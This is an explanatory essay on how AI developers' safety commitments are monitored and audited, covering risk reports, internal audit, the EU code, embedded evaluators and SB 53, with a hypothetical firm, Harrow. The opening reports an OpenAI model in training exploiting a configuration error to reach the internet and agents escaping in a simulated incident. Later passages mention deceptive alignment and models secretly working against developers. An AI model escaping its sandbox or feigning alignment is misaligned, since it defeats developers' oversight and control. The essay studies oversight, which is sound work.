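On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

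These are good figures, but a company can measure delay only for events it detects. If its monitors miss the worst breach of the year, the average delay doesn't change. OpenAI also ran its new system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and found that the system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The simulation is weaker evidence than the September breach, because engineers who know how an attack unfolded can design a monitor to catch it.

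*Open findings* are known weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed. If Harrow has 40 of them in June and 25 in September, its engineers may have fixed many of them, or its testers may have stopped looking for new ones. Readers can interpret the count only if they know how much testing was done. The company should also report the age and severity of each finding, because fixing fifteen minor faults doesn't make up for leaving a serious one open since spring.

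### Risk reports and safety cases

A company can do well on every indicator and still not know whether its model is safe enough to use. Somebody has to weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion, periodically for the developer's models as a group in a *risk report*, or for one system and one use in a *safety case*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its experts set out which catastrophes they considered, what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how well those work. They also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026.

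In each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in the previous one, changes to its roadmap, and any goals it failed to meet. This provides the written baseline that monitoring needs, since a reader can compare two reports and ask about the differences. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and some of them will know if it is wrong.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers are creating anyway.

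Outside review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a model can automate AI research to a degree defined in the policy and the public report leaves out important information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check excludes "substantive outcomes", which is an awkward omission because the system's main attraction is its focus on outcomes.

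A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is narrower and stricter than a safety framework, which covers a whole organisation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws this contrast and notes that a developer can use a safety case to explain how it followed its framework for one system, including the parts that call for judgement. The paper recommends safety cases for internal decisions such as whether to release a model, partly because weak points in an argument are easier to find once it is written out.

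Suppose Harrow wants to show that a model in training cannot do harm through the internet. It might argue that the network has no outside connection, that monitors will notice within minutes if the model finds one anyway, and that staff can then stop the model before it does damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. If a model does break out, as one did at OpenAI in September, the first claim fails. Harrow then knows which part of the argument to repair, and how much it must rely on monitors and staff until then.

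OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI does not claim to have reached this goal itself. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

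*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers have understood safety cases and their reasons for using them. It recommends the established methods of safety engineering and applies them to two hazards, including a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. That hazard is difficult to assess because good behaviour in tests would normally be the main evidence, but a deceptive model would also behave well in them.

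### Goals in place of promises

Anthropic's policy used to contain a much firmer commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models became dangerously capable before it had adequate safeguards. The revision of 24 February 2026 removed that general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the first. The roadmap is part of its own plans, but Anthropic describes the targets as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress towards them.

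Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the policy would require at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

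Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and responsible scaling officer, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would lose credibility when it talked about risk. Staying at the frontier also lets it do safety research on the strongest models.

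Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies and advocated the change, was more concerned with how the old promises affected the company internally. In Transformer's summary, he argued that they created pressure to understate what models could do, for little gain in safety. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to be useful, and wrote that a runner aiming for a personal best over five kilometres will finish faster than the same runner aiming for a world record.

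The pressure Karnofsky describes is a serious problem for honest monitoring. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work on it, the people who assess the model have a strong reason to conclude that it has not. Ambiguous tests make that conclusion easy to defend. A nonbinding goal reduces the temptation because a company that misses it suffers only some embarrassment, but that also gives the company less reason to meet it.

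Kaplan's argument is harder to assess because any leading developer could say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and if they all act on that argument, none will stop. Anthropic has retained one promise that addresses this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so in a close race it may never apply.

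Critics accepted some of the reasoning but still objected. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, granted that Anthropic may not make the world more dangerous by releasing a model when its rivals release similar ones. But he thought it would be more accurate for the company to say it "will not" commit to certain practices than that it "cannot", and he concluded that voluntary commitments don't work. The blogger Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In a second post, Zvi described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, and so cared less than usual about its exact wording.

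The objection about trust applies to the new goals as much as to the old promises. A company that rewrote its firmest commitment when it became inconvenient can also rewrite a roadmap. In Anthropic's favour, it has published its changes to the roadmap with dates and reasons, which is how outsiders know the moonshot deadline moved. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave it the highest overall grade of any developer. But publishing a change only lets outsiders object to it and gives them no power to prevent it.

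### The White House pact

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on self-monitoring, through an internal team that each signatory is to form. The accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. President Trump told reporters that he was "seeing tremendous self-policing". As of the newspaper's October report, the White House had not directly answered questions about how it would check the companies' conduct. OpenAI said it was also committed to embedding outside assessors.

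The accord leaves each team to decide what to measure. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports included in the voluntary commitments made under President Biden. One company's team could track coverage, delay and open findings while another's wrote a short memo twice a year, and both companies could say they had complied. Readers would have no common measure for comparing the two companies.

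David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". He also said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. At that pace, a company that reports on risk every three to six months may go through several models between reports. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. In both cases, though, Anthropic decides whether the difference is significant.

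## The case for independent oversight inside the company

Under both Anthropic's policy and the White House accord, many of the people who report on safety work also run it or decide its budget. Supporters of independent oversight want the board to hear from someone who neither runs the work nor decides its budget. Harrow's finance analyst needed such a person after finding a gap in October, but could report it only to the head of research.

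Everyone who normally reports on safety work has a reason to make it sound better than it is. A research lead who gave the safety team's chips to the next model has a reason not to report it. The safety team depends on that lead for chips, and it has its own reason to describe its projects as successful, because it may lose its budget if it reports failures. These incentives can leave a company's leaders poorly informed even if nobody lies. Campos and colleagues point out that when a company rewards good news at each level of management, its leaders may see only a small fraction of the information they need to judge risk.

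### The argument for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023; published in *Risk Analysis* in 2024) was among the first papers to argue that the boards of AI companies need a second source of information. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives know far more about it. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

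*Internal audit*, in Schuett's sense, is organisationally independent of senior management and usually reports to the board through the audit committee. A safety team that tests its own company's models is not internal audit, because it reports to management. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is. If a company has promised 10 percent of its compute to safety work, for example, the risk officer might report that the work received that share, and the head of audit might add that the figure includes compute used for a customer's content filter.

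Schuett wants auditors to examine judgements that developers now make about themselves. The people who build a model often test it as well, and their wish to release it may affect how they read the results. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge the interpretation. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework or treat it as a formality, especially where an honest answer would mean a costly pause. A company loses much less by admitting to a missed compute target, so it is probably under less pressure to hide one.

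Schuett concedes that auditors take up the time of executives and senior researchers, who may fear what they will find, and that audits can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks may disagree.

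Management can also capture the auditors, since executives can influence them informally even when the organisation chart shows them as independent. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every audit unit, so he wants external auditors and independent testers as well.

The benefits also depend on the auditors' skill. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and an auditor who cannot tell a safety experiment from a product training run will have to accept the team's label. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

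A more serious objection, which appears only in one of Schuett's footnotes, is that an organisation may gain more legitimacy from being seen to have an audit than from anything the audit finds. Schuett also tells developers that the first to set up internal audit would probably get most of the good publicity. A company could get that publicity even if its audit unit never found anything.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, since no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit unit when Schuett was writing. He cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run firms are more likely to invest in auditors.

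### One promise and three lines

Most listed companies, especially in finance, divide these duties using the *three lines model*. The first line runs the business and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line advises the first, monitors it and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board *assurance*, an evidence-backed statement about whether the company's controls work.

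Suppose Harrow, which promised 10 percent of its research compute to safety, applies that promise to each quarter. If it uses 50 million chip-hours for research from July to September, it must give 5 million to safety work.

The research leads are in the first line. The head of research signs for the 5 million chip-hours, and his staff allocate chips every week. Nobody else allocates chips, so only they can keep the promise. The safety team is also in the first line because it does the promised work.

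A risk team under the chief risk officer is the second line. In June it agrees with the head of research on what counts as safety work, and from July it compares the job log with the promise every week. By the end of July, safety work has used 0.5 million of the about 1.7 million chip-hours due by then. The risk team warns the head of research, who replies that safety will catch up in September. The team cannot move chips itself, but it can take the disagreement to the chief executive and then to the board.

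In October the internal auditors recalculate the total from the raw log instead of relying on the risk team's summary. They find 2 million chip-hours of safety work, or 4 percent. The head of research objects that safety has received 8.5 percent so far this year, which is true, but Harrow promised 10 percent each quarter. The auditors also ask what happened to the July warning and whether anyone has changed the definition of safety work since June. They send their report directly to the board's audit committee.

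The board can order management to make up the missing 3 million chip-hours by December. It can also accept the shortfall and announce it, or replace the executive responsible. If it does none of these, the promise fails even though the risk team and the auditors did their jobs.

The separation between them is easy to lose. If the auditors had helped write the definition in June, they would be checking their own work in October. Schuett reports that companies often implement the model poorly and then struggle to coordinate their checks. Directors who receive many uncoordinated reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue" while some risks go unchecked.

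### Who would have which powers

The main proposals give different bodies the power to decide, to challenge and to investigate.

| Body | Powers | Reports to | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Runs the risk process and challenges managers, but does not make their decisions | Senior management and the board | Risk register, indicators and records from the teams |
| Responsible scaling officer | Approves decisions on training and release, and oversees the safety policy | The board | Reports on models and safeguards, and concerns from staff |
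| Board risk or audit committee | Demands reports and questions executives; the full board can overrule or replace them | The full board | Reports from executives, risk staff and auditors |
| Internal audit | Investigates any process, but cannot order changes | The audit committee | In principle, everything it needs for an audit |
| Staff reporting channel | Receives concerns and passes them on | A risk officer, internal audit or directors, depending on the design | Whatever staff choose to report |

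Campos and colleagues keep the chief risk officer's role separate from chip allocation, because an officer who did both would be challenging his own decisions. But an officer who can only object may be easy to ignore unless the board listens.

Anthropic created the role of responsible scaling officer. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer's duties included approving training and release decisions and overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources to carry it out. An officer with these duties can correct a shortage of chips at once, whereas a chief risk officer would have to persuade someone else to do it. But the responsible scaling officer also has to judge whether their own correction was enough.

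A board committee's real power may be smaller than its formal power. Schuett recalls that the OpenAI directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 soon had to resign. The choice of committee also affects what directors ask. An audit committee would naturally check whether safety work received 10 percent, and a risk committee would ask whether 10 percent is enough. Financial companies often have both committees.

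Through a reporting channel, staff can disclose things that logs don't record, such as an instruction to relabel a product experiment as safety work. Schuett suggests internal audit as the contact point. Staff may trust auditors more than other units because auditors do not answer to management, and confidential information stays inside the company. He acknowledges that this is an unusual role for auditors.

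Anthropic's May 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer. A complaint that safety researchers never received their chips would go to the same person who oversees resources for the policy. Anthropic also committed to having a process for sending directors any reports about the officer's own conduct, but an employee might not know whether a shortage of chips counts as the officer's conduct.

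These proposals cover budgets in less detail than powers. Campos and colleagues want the chief risk officer to have a central risk team. Schuett writes that auditors need enough time and must be able to hire more staff as the company changes, but he relies on senior management to support them. An executive who cannot edit an audit report could still leave auditor posts unfilled. The audit committee could prevent this by approving the auditors' budget itself.

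### How to audit a budget or a schedule

Companies that want internal audit have to choose its scope, staff, frequency and access to information. Gomez and colleagues compare the options for audits of catastrophic-risk controls, but not for audits of budgets and schedules, so applying those options to Harrow goes beyond their paper.

Audits can be divided into three levels by scope. A model-level audit examines what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A system-level audit examines the surrounding controls, such as logs and access rules, and a governance-level audit examines who makes and oversees decisions. Findings about models are the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most to produce and go out of date fastest. Governance findings are cheap and last longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency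 Equifax had risk registers and written incident-response policies, but it had not fixed known weaknesses that attackers then used.

For Harrow's compute promise, a governance-level audit would establish who can change the allocation and whether directors were told about the shortfall. A system-level audit would test whether the log captures every job and whether staff can change the labels afterwards. An auditor who did only the governance-level audit might find signed minutes approving 10 percent and never learn that safety received 4 percent. A schedule audit may also need model-level testing, for instance to check whether a detector that the team reported as finished works.

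A company can staff its audit unit with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture in which an in-house head of audit brings in specialists. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may think the company is just assessing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the company. Gomez and colleagues think the mixture offers the best balance, though it takes more coordination. A company can also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit unit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

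A mix of internal and outside auditors would probably suit a compute audit. Harrow's job log shows the size and timing of models it has not announced, so Harrow would hesitate to send the log to another firm. Its own auditors could calculate the totals, and outside specialists could recheck a sample on Harrow's premises. If Harrow recruits an auditor from the safety team, she should wait before auditing that team's spending.

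The sample can be small. Suppose the auditors pick 200 of the 11 million chip-hours that Harrow recorded as safety work over the year, look up the jobs they belong to, and decide that 30 were not safety work. That is 15 percent, so the true total is probably about 9.4 million chip-hours, with a margin of error of roughly half a million. Safety's share of all research falls from 7 percent to about 6 percent. The auditors would need a second sample, from the rest of the log, to find safety work that other teams did under a different label.

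Gomez and colleagues report that companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. When the paper appeared in December 2025, leading AI developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. Companies can audit more often, but this takes up more of the audited teams' time. Auditors can also carry out unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks, or use software to test some controls continuously.

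An annual audit in January would describe Harrow's shortfall accurately, but by then the year's chips would be gone. Software could compare the log with the promise every day at little cost, and people could check a sample of labels each quarter. An unscheduled review that began on 1 October would finish between 12 and 26 November, leaving at least five weeks to return some chips. The best time to check a milestone is when the team reports it finished. Each audit takes hours from a safety team that may already be short of staff, so too many audits could harm the work they are meant to protect.

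Access determines how much the auditors can conclude. They may see governance documents, written procedures, interviews and other evidence of daily practice, and technical material such as logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a company withholds too much, its auditors can give only "limited assurance". Model weights are among the most dangerous things to share, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

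An audit of Harrow's compute promise requires the board minutes, the definition of safety work, the job log, and interviews with people who asked for chips and were refused. It does not require the model's weights, so security is a weaker reason to refuse this audit than to refuse an audit of the model itself.

### What the EU code requires

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to adopt some of these arrangements. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta is not on the list.

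The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Measure 8.1 tells signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, for managing them, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for providing assurance about it. Systemic risks are, broadly, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission presumes that a larger company complies if it takes all of these steps:

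- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for managing the risks those activities create.
- A different executive, who does not run such activities, supports and monitors the work.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board or a similar independent body, with the support of an audit unit or its equivalent and of outsiders where appropriate.

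These roles closely follow the three lines model. A company may also comply in some other way, and smaller companies have simpler options. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is also its chief scientist. If he is responsible for research as chief scientist, Anthropic would need another executive to do the monitoring, or a different way to show that it complies.

Measure 8.2 comes closest to a rule about safety budgets. Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and compute, to the people who manage systemic risks, who may not include every safety researcher. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them, but the code gives no amount. A company that promised safety 20 percent of its compute and delivered 5 percent could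 therefore still comply. The measure does require directors or executives to consider the allocation, even if the company has promised nothing.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a separate section on resource allocation. A developer that followed the template would have to write something about how it allocates resources, which would give an auditor a baseline.

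Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture". None of its examples is individually compulsory. They include anonymous staff surveys, reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities.

Signatories must also keep track of their main risk management decisions and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The public may see only a summary of the company's framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

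### How many developers provide for such bodies

Few developers' published frameworks describe these bodies in any detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept the promise they made at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, using 65 weighted criteria taken from Campos and colleagues. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the subject, 25 that it covers the subject partly, 50 moderately and 75 well. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment.

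Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The table gives the scores for governance as a whole and for three of the bodies.

| Developer | All risk governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
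| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |

No company scored above 25 percent for all three bodies. Anthropic had a risk officer but no designated board committee. OpenAI had a board safety committee that could demand reports, and its board could reverse management's decisions, but its framework did not mention internal audit. Microsoft scored highest for audit because it made its framework subject to independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

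A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 75 percent for governance, while the median company scored 20 percent. The gap was smaller in the other areas that Stelling and colleagues scored, such as risk analysis. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, most developers could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

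The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they do. Schuett observed in an earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), that most big technology companies have internal auditors who often neglect AI's risks to society, whereas medium-sized research labs usually have none. The zeros for Amazon and Meta therefore probably mean that their auditors have no stated role in AI safety, while Magic may have no auditors. Campos and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so a young developer that lists there would need one, though it might examine only the accounts.

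Companies may also have legal reasons to publish less. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came second for governance.

Some of these scores are now out of date because Anthropic has replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The current version keeps the responsible scaling officer and a yearly outside check that covers only procedure, so those features alone would probably not change Anthropic's scores much.

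The White House accord could change more, because it calls for auditors and a committee of independent directors. Its six signatories include OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, which scored zero for internal audit. Four of the six scored 10 percent or less for a board risk committee. But the accord has the auditors review the safety of models and their technical controls. A company could meet every deadline in the accord without asking an auditor to check whether safety work received the promised compute, money or staff.

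## The case for outside checks on internal records

Internal auditors can do their job well without the public learning what they found. When Harrow's auditors find that safety work received 4 percent of research compute in the third quarter, they tell the board, which may keep the figure private. People who favour outside checks think a company's report on its own safety work is credible only if outsiders can test it and the company faces consequences for false reporting.

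Audits and penalties each do less to deter false reports without the other. Harrow ended its year 5 million chip-hours short of its promise. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2, so keeping the promise would have cost another $10 million. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of exposing a false report, a company that cares only about money will lie unless the penalty is above $50 million. If an auditor is certain to expose it, a penalty above $10 million is enough to deter the company. Without a penalty, Harrow risks only embarrassment, however good the auditor is.

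Outsiders can also notice when a true statement leaves something out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. People who read only the public version could not see how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

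David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the White House accord no substitute for hard law and was worried about letting developers police themselves. He said in the Los Angeles Times that the accord gives them "a lot of freedom", and he expects very serious safety challenges soon. A company that volunteers for outside scrutiny can narrow or end it, much as Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it can't repeal a law.

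### What an auditor can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
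|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, written statements, some interviews | There are no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, compute allocation records, decision records, interviews across the company | Practice matched policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
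| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Anything the auditor asks for, with detailed compute accounts and continuous monitoring | The findings are very likely true, even if the company cut corners | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

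At level 1, an auditor checking Harrow's 10 percent promise would receive a signed statement that Harrow had kept it, and could do little to test that claim. From level 2, the auditor would have compute allocation records, and could use them to recalculate the share and find jobs that Harrow had mislabelled as safety work. But the auditor would have to assume that the records were complete. If the head of research had run a large job on rented chips and kept it out of the records, the total would be too low and the safety share too high. An auditor at level 3 would probably find the missing job. Level 4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and seems excessive for a safety budget.

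When the paper appeared in January 2026, some recent assessments had reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and recommended it as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. For now, an auditor could probably catch a careless developer but not one determined to cheat. Such an audit would still be useful, because relabelled jobs leave traces in an ordinary log.

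Audit findings go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it when an assumption fails. A June audit of Harrow, for example, should have lapsed in July, when the new data centre opened.

Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if developers took the advice. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations, though the paper describes quite frankly what an audit at each level can miss.

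### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of their terms.

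| Agreement | Task | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six METR staff get office space, company hardware and about the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
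| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people spend four months with selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, and talk to staff whom OpenAI selects | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
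| OpenAI and Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, test results and safety documents | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the inside of models | "Deep access" to models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

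Anthropic's agreement with METR is much broader than any of OpenAI's agreements, but it is also broader than Anthropic's agreements with other evaluators. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The companies did not readily offer these publication rights. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

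At OpenAI, the dispute is over assessors' contact with staff. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

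These limits would matter a great deal in a budget check. An instruction to relabel jobs as safety work would more likely be in a chat message than in a board paper. An employee might mention it to Apollo, but Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If neither happens, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

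Neither company's published terms include comparing safety spending with what the company promised. OpenAI's list of what assessors can see includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not budgets or compute allocation records. Zvi objects that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access instead. METR may therefore be able to see the compute figures, but the announcement does not require it to check them.

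METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training compute and headcount for a study of how fast the company is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). After reviewing the data, METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An evaluator with that kind of access could presumably also calculate the share of resources devoted to safety.

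Readers might have to take an outside evaluator's conclusions on trust if they cannot see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could help rivals go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about.

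### Making a false report expensive

Because evaluators can embarrass a company but cannot fine it, Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute allocation through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They suggest a report every two weeks with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research. The figures would first go into the framework that California's SB 53 requires and then, as soon as possible, into financial filings or reports under stricter regulation. They expect a chief executive and board who are liable for the figures to check them much more carefully.

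SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, but companies design those practices themselves, and the law sets no safety budget. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

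The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose Harrow writes its 10 percent promise into its framework, misses it, and publicly claims to have kept it. That might count as two violations, with a maximum fine of $2 million, while keeping the promise would have cost $10 million. For comparison, Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 averaged about $1.4 million an hour. Harrow could avoid the fine by lowering the promise and publishing a reason, or by never putting a number in the framework.

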